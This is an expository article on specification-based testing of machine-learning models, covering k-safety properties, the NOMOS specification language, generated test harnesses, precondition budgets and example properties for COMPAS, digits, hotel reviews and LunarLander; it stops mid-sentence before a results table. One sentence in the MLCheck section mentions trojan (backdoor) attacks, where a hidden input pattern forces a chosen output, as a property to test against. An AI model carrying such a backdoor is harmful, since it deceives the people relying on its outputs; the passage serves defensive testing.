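# Specification-based testing of neural models: from written properties to test harnesses, budgets and violations

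## Testing a model against a written property

Specification-based testing checks software against rules written beforehand. In outline, a user who wants to test a machine-learning model states a property, which is a claim about the model's inputs and outputs that should hold for every input it covers, such as "if income rises, a granted loan stays granted". A program then generates inputs, runs the model on them, checks the outputs against the property and records every violation. It stops when it reaches the user's limit on tests, time or money.

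Most of the method comes from ordinary software testing, where it is decades old. Its use on neural networks (models built from layers of simple numerical units, with settings learned from data) is more recent. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) presented NOMOS, a small language for writing such properties together with a framework that tests models against them. The "k" in the title is the number of model runs needed to show that a property has failed.

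### What accuracy leaves open

Engineers write the rules of a conventional program by hand, so a colleague can read the code to see how it treats income. A machine-learning algorithm infers the rules from data. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the main reason such systems are hard to reason about and test. A neural network's file contains a long list of numbers, none of which is by itself the rule about income.

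A tester can always call the model. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, therefore treat it as a mathematical function, M : X₁ × … × Xₙ → Y, where each Xᵢ is the set of values that one feature can take (such as income or number of children) and Y is the set of classes that the model can output. The tester enters an applicant's feature values and gets back a class. Testers call the model a black box because they don't need to see anything else about it.

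People usually judge such a function by its accuracy, which is the share of labelled examples, normally ones held back from training, on which its output matches the label. Accuracy measures the function only on those examples. The loan property concerns pairs of applicants, and most possible pairs are not in any dataset.

Sharma and Wehrheim use a table of five bank customers to show that a model can fit its data perfectly and still violate a property that the data satisfies. The table lists each customer's income in thousands of dollars, number of children, length of current contract and size of loan. In the table, a longer contract never goes with a smaller loan. A decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of simple comparisons, assigns all five customers the correct loan. For contracts shorter than 10, it outputs "no" below an income of 30 and "high" from 30 upwards. For contracts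 of 10 or more, it outputs "medium" below an income of 50 and "high" from 50 upwards. A customer with an income of 30 and no children therefore gets a "high" loan with a contract of 9 but a "medium" loan with a contract of 10.

A model that outputs "no" for everybody would match only two of the five rows, but it would never break the rule about contracts, because its output never changes. Christakis and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate model can violate a property that a less accurate one satisfies. In a mild example from their experiments, they trained a neural network with 74% accuracy and a decision tree with 72% on COMPAS, a data set about the risk that offenders will commit further crimes. The network violated seven of the twelve properties they had written, with an average of 960 distinct violations, while the tree violated six, with an average of about 295. Two models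 that differ by two points of accuracy are not enough to establish a trend. A network that read handwritten digits with 97% accuracy also failed the one property they wrote for it, which was that if it labels a blurred digit correctly, it should label the sharp original correctly too.

The best current language models show a related gap. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related prompts. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and across the variants in a family. The benchmark doesn't test a written property, but its results show that an average over single answers can hide disagreement between answers that should agree.

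Developers test for more than accuracy, but unevenly. Openja and colleagues read the test code of 11 open-source machine-learning projects and found tests for 17 kinds of property, broadly defined to include efficiency. Only 20% to 30% of those kinds appeared frequently.

### The oracle problem

Inputs beyond the labelled data are easy to produce, since a short program can invent a million loan applicants, but the model's outputs are hard to judge because nobody has labelled these inputs. Someone or something has to decide whether the answer for an invented applicant was acceptable. Testers call whatever does this an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect for a given input.

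Barr and colleagues sort the known remedies by where the oracle comes from. Testers can take it from a formal specification or derive it from other material, such as an earlier version of the same program. Some failures, such as crashes, are wrong in almost any program, so detecting them takes no special knowledge. Where none of this is enough, a person checks the outputs by hand, which is slow and expensive.

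Most of these options are weak for a loan model. Wrong decisions don't cause crashes. A complete specification would give the correct decision for every possible applicant, and a bank that had one would hardly need to train a model. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, explains that language models are even harder to check because a question or a request for a summary may have many acceptable answers, and the same prompt can produce different ones on different runs.

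The practical solution is to use a weaker oracle. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A well-chosen property gives an oracle that is complete but not sound. No correct model fails it, but many incorrect ones pass, including the model that refuses everybody. Such an oracle can expose errors but cannot confirm that the outputs it accepts are correct.

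### Two older answers from software testing

In property-based testing, the programmer writes a general rule and a tool generates the examples. Claessen and Hughes (2000) built such a tool, *QuickCheck*, for the programming language Haskell. One of their rules is that joining two lists and reversing the result should give the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. QuickCheck generates random pairs of lists, 100 by default, and evaluates the rule on each pair. When Claessen and Hughes deliberately left the change of order out of the rule, the first test failed and the tool printed the two lists responsible, [2] and [−2, 1], which are short enough to check by hand.

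Many rules hold only under a condition. For example, inserting a number into a list should leave the list ordered only if it was ordered to begin with. QuickCheck discards candidates that don't meet the condition and draws new ones until it has 100 valid tests or has tried 1,000 candidates. Claessen and Hughes warn that this filtering leaves mostly short lists, because short random lists are far more likely to be in order than long ones. In one run that passed all 100 tests, only 19 tests used a list with more than one element, so an insertion function that failed on longer lists might well have passed. They preferred to write a generator that produces ordered lists directly, which removes the need for filtering.

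The Python library described in Hypothesis' *Quickstart* is a similar tool that also generates 100 random inputs by default. Its "assume" command discards unsuitable inputs, and after a failure the library prints a "falsifying example".

Random inputs and a rule are enough to test list reversal, because the rule is easy to state exactly. Metamorphic testing is for programs whose correct output nobody knows. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points, x and y, in a network. Confirming that a route is the shortest is impractical in a large network. But if every link can carry traffic both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. The tester can run the program again with the end points swapped and compare the distances. If they differ, the tester knows the program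 is wrong without knowing the true distance. The tester can also pick a point along the returned route and check that the shortest distances from x to that point and from that point to y add up to the total.

Chen and colleagues noticed that testers usually set aside a test once it passed. Their scheme instead uses a passing test to create the next one. Agreement between the two runs proves little by itself, because the program can be wrong by the same amount in both.

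Today, a metamorphic relation means an expected relation between the outputs for an input and for a transformed version of it. Zheng and colleagues divide the procedure into four steps: choose a source input, transform it into a follow-up input, run the system on both, and check the relation. Their example is a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" should receive the same label, whatever that label is. This relation is reasonable with three labels, but on a five-star scale the two sentences might properly receive different scores, and the test would then report an error where the model had made none. Every correct model must satisfy the relation, and no tool can guarantee that the user has picked such a relation.

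In NOMOS, the user writes a rule and a program supplies the inputs, as in QuickCheck. The rule may compare the outputs of several runs, as in metamorphic testing.

### One test of a loan model, by hand

Suppose a bank's model takes an applicant's details and outputs "grant" or "deny". The bank wants the model to satisfy the property from the opening paragraph, that a granted loan stays granted if income rises and nothing else changes.

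The tester copies the record of an applicant who earns 50,000 a year and changes the income in the copy to 55,000. Before running the model, the tester checks the precondition, which the inputs must meet for the test to count. Here, the copy must have a higher income than the original and match it in every other field, which it does. If the copy's income were 48,000, the tester would discard the pair, because the property does not cover decreases in income.

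The tester then makes two model calls (queries to the model under test), one with the applicant on 50,000 and one with the applicant on 55,000. Next, the tester checks the postcondition, the condition that the outputs must meet: if the model outputs "grant" at 50,000, it must also output "grant" at 55,000. There are four possible combinations of outputs.

| Output at 50,000 | Output at 55,000 | Verdict |
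|---|---|---|
| grant | grant | pass |
| grant | deny | violation |
| deny | grant | pass |
| deny | deny | pass |

A test is the whole procedure, from one valid pair of inputs to one verdict. A test that meets the precondition but fails the postcondition is a violation, which Christakis and colleagues call a bug. If this test ends in a violation, and the bank wants the property to hold, then the bank knows that at least one of the two decisions is wrong. The test doesn't show which one, but it also doesn't need a label for whether this person deserved a loan.

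Two of the passes in the table are weak evidence. When the output at 50,000 is "deny", the postcondition holds whatever the output at 55,000 is, so the test could not have failed. A model that denies nearly everyone will pass nearly every test of this property for that reason alone.

Some properties can be tested with a single call to the model. Christakis and colleagues give the example that a person with no income should not get a loan. A tester can check this on one applicant, because the rule itself gives the right answer and no second output is needed for comparison.

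One pair of applicants provides very little evidence, so a program repeats the procedure with new applicants and new raises until it reaches a budget, the limit the user sets on the run. In their experiments, Christakis and colleagues set the budget at 5,000 tests per property, counting only tests that met the precondition. The loan property would require 10,000 model calls under that budget.

### Testing, verification and benchmarking

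Testing looks for violations by running the model on particular inputs. Verification proves mathematically that no input meeting the precondition causes a violation. Benchmarking scores a model's average performance on a fixed set of tasks.

Testing covers far fewer inputs than verification, even for the loan model. If incomes run from 0 to 200,000 in whole units, a single applicant has about 20 billion possible pairs of a lower and a higher income, even with every other field fixed. A budget of 5,000 tests covers almost none of them. Christakis and colleagues therefore leave for future work the tools that certify a property for all inputs.

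Verification can still help a tester find violations. Sharma and Wehrheim train a decision tree to imitate the black-box model. The tree serves as a surrogate model, a simpler and transparent stand-in. They translate it into logical formulas and pass these to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. If the solver finds a pair of inputs that breaks the property in the tree, they run the real model on that pair to check whether it fails too. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the proof covers only the tree, and the bank's model may still contain violations wherever the tree imitates it badly.

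## Which properties can be written down, and in what language

The sentence "a granted loan stays granted if income rises" is clear to a bank employee. A program has to know exactly which pairs of applicants the sentence covers and which pairs of outputs break it. The precondition, here called P, and the postcondition, Q, supply this. For k inputs and a model M, the property reads:

For all inputs x₁, …, xₖ: if P(x₁, …, xₖ) holds, then Q(x₁, …, xₖ, M(x₁), …, M(xₖ)) holds.

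A claim of this form is a k-safety property. For the loan property, k is 2, x₁ is the original applicant, x₂ is the copy with the higher income, and P and Q are the two conditions from the test worked by hand. The rule that a person with no income should not get a loan mentions only one applicant, so it is a 1-safety property.

The term "k-safety" comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves facts about programs. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah, 2019) defines a k-safety property as one where any violation can be proved with at most k of the system's runs, and where no further behaviour can undo that proof. Its main example is noninterference, a security policy under which two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs. If the outputs differ, something secret has leaked into them, and detecting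 the leak requires comparing two runs.

For a deterministic model, a run is an input together with its output. A violation is then a short list of these pairs, which anyone can check by calling the model again. Every 2-safety property is also a 3-safety property, because a tester can add a third run that makes no difference, so people usually quote the smallest k for which a property is k-safety.

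### Three familiar properties

Common versions of robustness, fairness and monotonicity are 2-safety properties, meaning each compares a model's outputs for two inputs. Researchers had written many separate tools for these properties before Christakis and colleagues pointed this out.

| Property | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity in feature i | xᵢ < yᵢ, and all other features are equal | M(x) ≤ M(y) |
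| Individual fairness for sensitive feature s | xₛ ≠ yₛ, and all other features are equal | M(x) = M(y) |
| Robustness | x and y differ by no more than a small amount ε | M(x) = M(y) |

Monotonicity needs outputs that have an order, such as "deny" below "grant". With that order, the loan property is monotonicity in income.

The fairness row follows the definition in *MLCHECK* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021), which presents a testing tool of the same name. A sensitive feature is one that should not affect the decision, such as race. The definition covers only direct use of that feature, so a model that does not use race but relies on postcode satisfies it, even where postcode largely reveals race.

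The robustness row is too strong if x and y can be any images. A series of small pixel changes can turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8. If no small change may alter the label, every picture in the series must have the same label, including the 3 and the 8. Only a model that gives all images the same label could satisfy the rule. The usual remedy is to restrict x to real images from a dataset and let y be any image close to x.

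Some useful properties need three runs of the model to check. *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025) tests models that translate code from one programming language to another. One of its rules takes two functions and merges them into a third, which has an extra parameter to choose between the two bodies. The model translates all three functions. The translation of the merged function should have one more parameter than the other two translations combined, so detecting a violation requires all three outputs.

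### The NOMOS language, statement by statement

NOMOS gives users a fixed layout for writing such properties. The table explains the specification that Christakis and colleagues wrote for COMPAS. Under this specification, if the number of felonies on a person's record increases, the predicted risk of reoffending should not decrease.

| Statement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `import compas;` | makes the user's Python functions for this dataset available |
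| `input x1;` | declares an input, here one person's record |
| `var v1 := getFeat(x1, 1);` | reads the number of felonies from the record |
| `var v2 := v1 + randInt(1, 10);` | adds a random number from 1 to 10 |
| `var x2 := setFeat(x1, 1, v2);` | makes a copy of the record with the higher number |
| `requires v2 <= 20;` | states the precondition |
| `output d1;` and `output d2;` | declare names for the two outputs |
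| `{ d1 = predict(x1)` and `d2 = predict(x2) }` | call the model, in ordinary Python |
| `ensures d1 <= d2;` | states the postcondition, with 0 for low risk, 1 for medium and 2 for high |

A specification must have at least one input and exactly one block of Python. Everything else is optional. If there are several `requires` lines, all of them must hold, and the same is true of `ensures` lines. Only an `ensures` line can mention outputs, because the harness checks the `requires` lines before it calls the model.

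In the formal definition, P would require that x₂ has more felonies than x₁ and is otherwise identical. In the NOMOS version, the `var` lines build x₂ to meet this condition, so the `requires` line only has to exclude records with an implausible number of felonies.

The specification is also narrower than the English sentence because it never adds more than 10 felonies at once. For this property, that restriction loses nothing below the limit of 20. If the risk never falls when the count goes from 2 to 10 or from 10 to 17, it can't fall when the count goes from 2 to 17. This argument depends on the postcondition being an ordering and would not apply to a different kind of rule.

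The direction in which a test changes an input can affect how many violations it finds. Christakis and colleagues wrote their twelve COMPAS properties in six pairs. In the pair about misdemeanours, one rule is that the risk should not fall when the number rises, and the other is that the risk should not rise when the number falls. Over all inputs, these are the same property, because two records that break one rule also break the other in reverse order. Yet testing found about 620 distinct violations of the first rule in their neural network and only 4 of the second. Each test starts from a real record and changes it, so the direction determines which pairs of records the test can reach. For example, if most people in the data have few misdemeanours, most tests cannot lower the number by much.

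The core language is small. Its published grammar has expressions for "not", "and", "equals" and "less than", from which users can build other comparisons. Users extend what it can express by adding Python functions, such as one that blurs an image. In the project's code repository, Rigorous-Software-Engineering's *NOMOS*, each dataset has a `helper.py` file with functions for loading the model and the inputs. To support code translation, *Automatically Testing Functional Properties of Code Translation Models* (2023) added seven functions that transform programs and five that inspect them.

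This flexibility makes a specification harder to interpret. The line `blur(x1)` doesn't show how strong the blur is, so two people can run the same specification with different helper functions and test different properties.

In *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models*, Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis later added a statement that gives the range of a function's results, such as `returns predict [0,9];` for a model that reads digits. The statement doesn't change the property, but their tool, LaZ, uses the range to determine when a model call can no longer affect the verdict.

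### Digits, hotel reviews and a lunar lander

The specification for handwritten digits takes an image x1, makes a blurred copy x2 and looks up the correct label v1 in the dataset. Its postcondition, `d2==v1 ==> d1==v1`, requires that if the model labels the blurred copy correctly, it also labels the original correctly. This is not monotonicity in a feature, because no feature records how blurred an image is, and blurring may change almost every pixel.

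Every violation of this rule is a sharp, labelled image that the model gets wrong. When the images come from the test set, the ordinary accuracy score already includes these errors. Testing the property shows which errors are hardest to excuse, because the model gave the right answer for the blurred version, which contains less information. Christakis and colleagues use the same pattern for spoken commands, with white noise in place of blur.

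The hotel-review specification builds each test from two reviews in the dataset, x1 and x2. Each review has a section for what the guest liked and a section for what the guest disliked. The specification creates a third review, x3, by adding the complaints from x2 to those in x1. The model then labels x1 and x3 as positive (0) or negative (1), and the postcondition `d1 <= d3` on these labels requires that the extra complaints don't turn a negative label into a positive one. The property is 2-safety, even though it involves three reviews, because the k in k-safety counts runs of the model, and the model never runs on x2.

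LunarLander is a computer game in which a spacecraft must land on its legs on uneven ground. The model under test is a policy, which chooses at each moment whether to fire an engine. The specification pairs a starting position s1 with an easier one, s2, in which the ground is lower and the spacecraft has more time to land. A policy that lands from s1 should also land from s2.

The force of each engine burst is partly random, so in a single pair of games the spacecraft could land from the harder start and crash from the easier one by chance. The specification therefore calls for ten games from each start and counts the wins from the harder start in o1 and from the easier start in o2. The postcondition is `o1 <= o2`, which Isychev and colleagues explain as requiring the spacecraft to land at least as often from the easier start. Each test takes 20 runs, which makes this a 20-safety property.

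The number 20 depends on what counts as one run. Each game calls the policy once per step, but the specification treats the whole game as a single run. Enişer notes that a function returning the results of all ten games at once would make this a 2-safety property. The test would still take the same amount of computation.

In each round, both games use the same random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. This is meant to reduce false violations. Suppose a policy correctly does better from the easier start, winning 90% of games there and 80% from the harder one. If all 20 games were independent, it would still win more games from the harder start than from the easier one in about 16% of tests, and each of those tests would count as a violation.

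A violation is more conclusive when both games share a seed. If o1 is greater than o2, the policy must have won the harder game and lost the easier one with the same random draws in at least one round. Enişer argues that this loss was avoidable, because the decisions that avoided a crash in the harder game would also have avoided one in the easier game.

An avoidable loss doesn't necessarily show that the policy has a bug. Enişer separates a "seed-bug", where the policy fails with one particular seed although another policy would succeed, from a bug, where the policy's overall chance of failure is higher than it needs to be. A decision that leads to a crash with one sequence of engine bursts might be the best choice across all the others. In his LunarLander experiments, which used a related method, 99% of the seed-bugs found by his basic method also counted as bugs under the stricter test,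 so the distinction rarely mattered there.

### Assume and assert in MLCheck

MLCheck users write their properties in Python with two functions, `Assume` for the precondition and `Assert` for the postcondition. The code for individual fairness closely follows the mathematical definition. The user sets `s` to the position of the sensitive feature and loops over all the features, assuming `x[i] != y[i]` at position `s` and `x[i] == y[i]` everywhere else. After the loop, the user asserts that `mut.predict(x)` equals `mut.predict(y)`, where `mut` is the model under test.

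An MLCheck user describes which pairs of people are acceptable, and the tool passes that description to a solver that searches for them. In NOMOS, the practical way to write fairness is for the user to construct the second person by copying one record and changing the sensitive field with `setFeat`. The user could instead declare two inputs and require them to match in all fields but one, but NOMOS draws each input at random. Two random people almost never match so closely, so the program would discard nearly every pair.

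Describing the pairs is closer to the definition, but it works only for conditions that MLCheck can translate into logic. Blurring an image or playing a game is far easier to write as a program. Sharma and colleagues also restrict MLCheck to properties without randomness and to models trained on labelled examples, and each restriction excludes the lunar lander.

Several of their properties need only one run. If a model assigns several labels to each item, anything it labels a dog should also have the label "animal", and nothing should be labeled both a dog and a cat. Another property concerns trojan attacks, in which an attacker arranges for a hidden pattern in the input to force a chosen output. The property is that every input with the pattern gets that output. This is undesirable, so a counterexample is welcome because it shows an input on which the attack fails.

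### Claims about averages

Suppose a bank wants its model to be right about at least 90% of future applicants. No finite list of decisions can show that the model violates this requirement, because enough correct decisions later could still bring the average up to 90%. The requirement is therefore not a k-safety property for any k, as Finkbeiner and colleagues define the term.

The answer changes if the bank fixes a list of 1,000 labelled applicants and requires at least 900 correct outputs. Any 101 errors then prove a violation, whatever the other outputs are, so this is a 101-safety property. It is also a much narrower claim, because it covers only the applicants on the list.

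Group fairness raises the same problem. One version requires the share of approved applicants to be nearly equal in two groups, A and B:

|Pr(M(X) = grant | X is in A) − Pr(M(X) = grant | X is in B)| ≤ 0.05

Here X is an applicant drawn at random from some population. No single pair of applicants can show that a model violates this rule. The same model may satisfy it in one city and violate it in another, because the rule depends on both the model and the population. Individual fairness, by contrast, doesn't depend on how common each kind of applicant is.

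A user could still write something similar in NOMOS, since the block of Python may contain any code. For example, the code could call the model on 100 random applicants from each group and compare the approval rates. But a violation would mean only that the gap was too large in that sample. If the true approval rate were exactly 50% in both groups, more than 40% of such samples would show a gap of over five percentage points. A pass-or-fail verdict on each sample is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate with a margin of error. The lunar lander specification, which compares totals over ten games, has a mild form of the same problem.

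Claims that something exists are also hard to refute by testing. A bank might promise that every rejected applicant would get the loan at some higher income. To refute this for one applicant, a tester would have to try every higher income. With whole-number incomes up to 200,000, that could take about 200,000 model calls. If incomes had no upper limit, no number of calls would be enough.

### Conditions that nobody can compute

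The examples so far all have preconditions that a short program can check. A driving model that receives camera images might have to satisfy the rule "if the car ahead is close and in the same lane, do not accelerate". This rule has the form of a 1-safety property, but no one knows how to write part of its precondition, "the car ahead is in the same lane", as a formula over the image's pixel values.

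NOMOS would accept a helper function called `sameLane`, but somebody would have to supply it. The obvious candidate is another neural network, which also makes mistakes. If it places a car from the next lane in the same lane, the test may report a violation where the driving model behaved correctly. If it misses a car, the program discards a test that should have counted. People can label the images by hand instead, but that brings back the manual work that automatic testing was meant to avoid. They can also generate new images from a description of the scene, but then someone has to check that the images match the description.

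The blurred-digit rule avoids this difficulty because it concerns what the tester did to the image. The program blurred x2 itself, so it does not have to check whether x2 is blurred. Rules about changes to an image are therefore much easier to write than rules about what the image shows.

### Rules that are themselves wrong

A specification can be precise and computable but still false. The hotel-review rule assumes that adding text from the complaints section always makes a review more negative. But a guest might write in that section, "My only complaint is that we had to go home." Adding this sentence to a lukewarm review makes it more positive, so a model could correctly change its label from negative to positive, and the test would report a violation. Sarcasm can cause a similar problem, because a long list of mock complaints can read as praise.

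Christakis and colleagues found an average of about 795 distinct violations of this rule in runs of 5,000 tests. Jokes probably don't account for most of them, but someone would have to read the reviews to determine how many are the model's fault.

Some rules for code translation are also doubtful. One requires the translated program to have as many loops as the original. This is reasonable for a translation that stays close to the source, but a good translator might replace a loop that adds up numbers with Python's built-in `sum` function. Another rule is that the translation should compile if the original does. Enişer points out that this may be impossible when the program relies on a library function with no counterpart in the new language.

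His solution is to compare two translations. He renames one parameter in the original program, which doesn't change what the program does, and has the model translate both versions. Either both translations should compile or neither should. A missing library function affects both equally, so it no longer causes a violation. If only one compiles, the name change led the model to make an error. This rule is weaker than one that checks a single translation, but its violations are more convincing evidence of a fault in the model.

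Rules that change one field and hold the rest fixed can also describe people who don't exist. Christakis and colleagues test a credit-risk model with the rule that more years of employment should not make an applicant less likely to receive credit. Applied carelessly, this rule could produce a 20-year-old with fifteen years of work experience, for whom the right decision is unclear. The user can exclude such cases with a `requires` line, but has to think of them first.

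### Who decides that a property should hold

Christakis and colleagues write that, in practice, users define the properties, and a property expresses what those users expect of the model in their own setting. NOMOS cannot judge whether the expectation is sensible, and people can reasonably disagree about it. For example, another of the credit rules is that an applicant whose instalments take up a larger share of income should not be more likely to receive credit. One lender may see high instalments as a strain on the applicant's budget, while another may like them because they pay off the debt sooner. The two lenders could therefore write specifications that contradict each other.

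The COMPAS rule about felonies is more intuitive, but it is also an expectation. Suppose people with very long records in some group reoffend less often, perhaps because they are older when released, and the dataset doesn't record age. A model that predicted reoffending accurately for this group would violate the rule. A court might still insist on the rule because it believes a longer record should never help a defendant. That is a judgement about how to treat people, which a tester can't settle by running the model.

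A risk score can also satisfy the rule and still be wrong. Like the loan model that refuses everybody, a model that rates every person as medium risk breaks none of the twelve COMPAS properties.

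## How a property is turned into a test harness

A program called the translator reads a NOMOS specification and writes the test harness, a Python program that generates inputs, calls the model, checks the postcondition and records the result. The specification can't test anything by itself because it has no loop, no counters and no instruction for what to do when a record fails the precondition. The harness adds all of these.

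### From specification to Python

The translator works like a compiler for a small programming language. The NOMOS grammar, in the file `Nomos.g4`, defines which statements the language allows and in what order. The parser generator ANTLR4 turns this file into a lexer, which splits text into words and symbols, and a parser, which works out how they fit together. Whoever installs NOMOS runs ANTLR4 once, and the resulting parser can then read any specification.

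The parser produces a syntax tree. For the COMPAS line `requires v2 <= 20;`, the tree has a node for the precondition and, below it, a node for the comparison, with `v2` on one side and 20 on the other. If the user forgets the semicolon, the line doesn't fit the grammar and the parser reports an error.

A specification can fit the grammar and still make no sense, so Christakis and colleagues check the tree before they translate it. Their paper doesn't list the checks, but compilers typically check that every name is declared. A specification that declares `x1` and then changes a feature of `x3` would fail that check.

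The translator then writes some Python for each part of the tree. For the felony property, the main correspondences are these:

| Specification | Generated Python |
|---|---|
| `input x1;` | `x1 = compas.randInput()` |
| `var v2 := v1 + randInt(1, 10);` | `v2 = v1 + compas.randInt(1,10)` |
| `requires v2 <= 20;` | `if not(v2 <= 20):` followed by code that counts a rejection and restarts the loop |
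| `d1 = predict(x1)` | `d1 = compas.predict(x1)` |
| `ensures d1 <= d2;` | `if d1 <= d2:` followed by code that counts a pass, and otherwise a violation |

The `output` lines need no counterpart, because Python creates a variable when the program first assigns a value to it.

Rigorous-Software-Engineering's code repository for the project gives a single command that translates this specification and saves the result as `harness_felony_inc.py`. To run the harness, the user supplies a random seed, the path to the model file and the number of tests. The model is separate from the harness, so the user can retrain and retest it without repeating the translation.

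### The loop, with three tests

Rewritten as pseudocode, the generated program for the felony property does the following:

```
while budget > 0:
    x1 = a random record from the input source
    v1 = the number of felonies in x1
    v2 = v1 + a random whole number from 1 to 10
    x2 = a copy of x1 with v2 felonies

    if v2 > 20:
        rejected = rejected + 1
        return to the top of the loop

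    d1 = the model's output for x1
    d2 = the model's output for x2

    if d1 <= d2:
        passed = passed + 1
    else:
        violations = violations + 1
        record the violation

    budget = budget - 1
```

Suppose the budget is 5,000 tests and the first three records have 2, 3 and 14 felonies. The random increases and the model's outputs below are invented. As before, 0 means low risk, 1 medium and 2 high.

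| Felonies in x1 | Increase | Felonies in x2 | Output for x1 | Output for x2 | Result | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 1 | pass | 4,999 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 1 | violation | 4,998 |
| 14 | 9 | 23 | not called | not called | rejected | 4,998 |

In the first test, five more felonies raise the predicted risk from low to medium, which the property allows. In the second, four more felonies lower the risk from high to medium. The harness records this violation with a hash, a short code computed from the random choices, and later uses the hash to spot duplicates. The third candidate fails the precondition because 23 is above the limit of 20. The harness discards it before calling the model, and the budget stays the same.

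After a rejection, the harness draws a new record as well as a new increase, so the completed tests include a smaller share of people with long records than the input source does. A record with 10 felonies or fewer always meets the precondition. One with 14 fails if the increase is 7 or more, which happens four times in ten, and one with 19 fails nine times in ten. Claessen and Hughes had the same problem in QuickCheck, where filtering for ordered lists left mostly short ones.

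### When the precondition is rarely met

Rejected candidates don't count toward the test budget, so the published loop doesn't limit their number. This is harmless in the felony example as long as few people have long records. If a share p of candidates meets the precondition, B tests require B/p candidates on average. When one candidate in a hundred is suitable, 5,000 tests require about 500,000 candidates.

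Rejecting a candidate takes little time because the harness doesn't call the model. Christakis and colleagues report that model calls took 93% to 99% of the testing time for their neural networks. If the rest was spent generating candidates, and few were rejected, a precondition that one candidate in a hundred meets would make a run roughly two to eight times as long. If only one in 100,000 met it, a run that normally takes five minutes would take more than three days.

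If no candidate can meet the precondition, the loop never ends. The user might have made a mistake, such as requiring `v2 < v1` after adding to `v1`. The precondition can also be reasonable but impossible to meet with the available data. For example, a rule about people with at least 15 felonies would run forever on a dataset in which nobody has more than 12. The harness prints its summary only at the end, so the user could not tell a slow run from an endless one. The loop counts rejections, but the published version never uses that count to stop.

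The solution is a cap, which takes two more lines in the branch that handles rejections:

```
    if v2 > 20:
        rejected = rejected + 1
        if rejected > 10 * the number of tests requested:
            stop, and report how many tests were completed
        return to the top of the loop
```

If 5,000 tests were requested, this harness would stop after 50,000 rejections. It should report that outcome separately from a pass. Otherwise, a run that completed 37 tests without a violation could look the same as one that completed all 5,000.

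Tools for property-based testing already have such limits. QuickCheck's `maxDiscardRatio` setting limits the number of discarded tests per successful test. In an example from ScalaTest, a testing library for the programming language Scala, a factor of 4 with 100 tests means the library can discard up to 400 candidates before it labels the result "Exhausted". In Python, Hypothesis (2016) raises an error if a test's assumption is always false, instead of "silently doing the wrong thing".

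A fixed ratio also stops some runs that would have finished. With a factor of 4, a run will usually stop early if fewer than one candidate in five is suitable, even when the user would have waited. Hypothesis used to stop after ten attempts per requested test. A later release instead stops when a statistical test gives 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of candidates are suitable. If 1% were suitable, the chance of 459 rejections in a row would be 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1%. A few hundred attempts without success are therefore enough to justify stopping, although they don't prove that the precondition is impossible to satisfy.

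Generating suitable inputs is better still, because it avoids rejections, and Hypothesis does this where it can. In the felony example, a helper function could choose the increase only from values that keep the total at 20 or below. The harness would then reject only people who already have 20 or more felonies. Some rejections can't be avoided. When Enişer tests code translation by renaming a parameter, a precondition checks that the renaming succeeded. A function with no parameters has nothing to rename, so the harness must reject it and choose another.

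### What the user still has to write

The generated harness calls functions that the specification names but doesn't define. For COMPAS, these include `randInput`, which draws a record, `getFeat`, `setFeat` and `predict`. Someone has to write them for each dataset, along with any special functions such as `blur`. The translator doesn't check that these functions work as intended, and a mistake in one can produce violations that the model didn't cause.

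It is easy to code the outputs the wrong way round. The hotel-review specification uses 0 for a positive review and 1 for a negative one, but many datasets do the opposite. If `predict` returned 1 for positive, the harness would test the reverse of the rule that extra complaints must not make a review more positive. It would report a violation whenever the complaints correctly changed a positive label to a negative one, and it would count the real violations as passes. The specification states the intended coding only in a comment, which has no effect on the test.

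A mistake in `label`, the function that looks up the right answer for a digit, could also make the harness report a false violation. Suppose the model classifies a sharp 4 correctly but classifies the blurred copy as a 9. If `label` returns the label of the next image in the file, and that image is a 9, the harness will count the blurred image as correctly labelled and the sharp one as incorrectly labelled, and report a violation.

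The harness can also read the wrong column. The felony specification uses feature 1. If someone saves the data again with the columns in a different order, feature 1 might be the person's age. The harness would then add up to ten years to people's ages and report a violation whenever the predicted risk fell, although a lower risk for an older person may well be right. The precondition would still set a limit of 20, so the harness would reject almost every adult, and an unusually long run would be the first sign of the mistake.

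Calling the model can also introduce randomness. Christakis and colleagues trained their speech and hotel-review networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Prediction code normally turns dropout off, but if a helper function left it on, the same review could receive different labels on two calls, and some violations would be due to chance.

Some mistakes hide violations instead. If `setFeat` changed the original record rather than a copy, x1 and x2 would be the same record. A deterministic model would then give the same output for both, so every test of the felony property would pass.

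The user can catch some of these errors with a trial run in which the transformation does nothing, so x2 is identical to x1. A deterministic model can't violate the felony property in that case, so any violation must come from the harness or from randomness in the call. This trial doesn't reveal reversed outputs or a wrong column. To find those, the user has to print a few violations and read the records.

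### What the first evaluation found

Christakis and colleagues tested their harnesses on models they had trained themselves. The 2023 published version of their paper covers 32 properties on seven datasets, 26 of which were violated by at least one model. Their 2022 preprint had 30 properties on six datasets, with 24 violated. The published version added BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross rough ground, and the robot's policy violated both of its properties.

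The researchers ran each 5,000-test harness with ten random seeds and averaged the number of distinct violations. Their results for COMPAS show how much this number depends on the property and the model:

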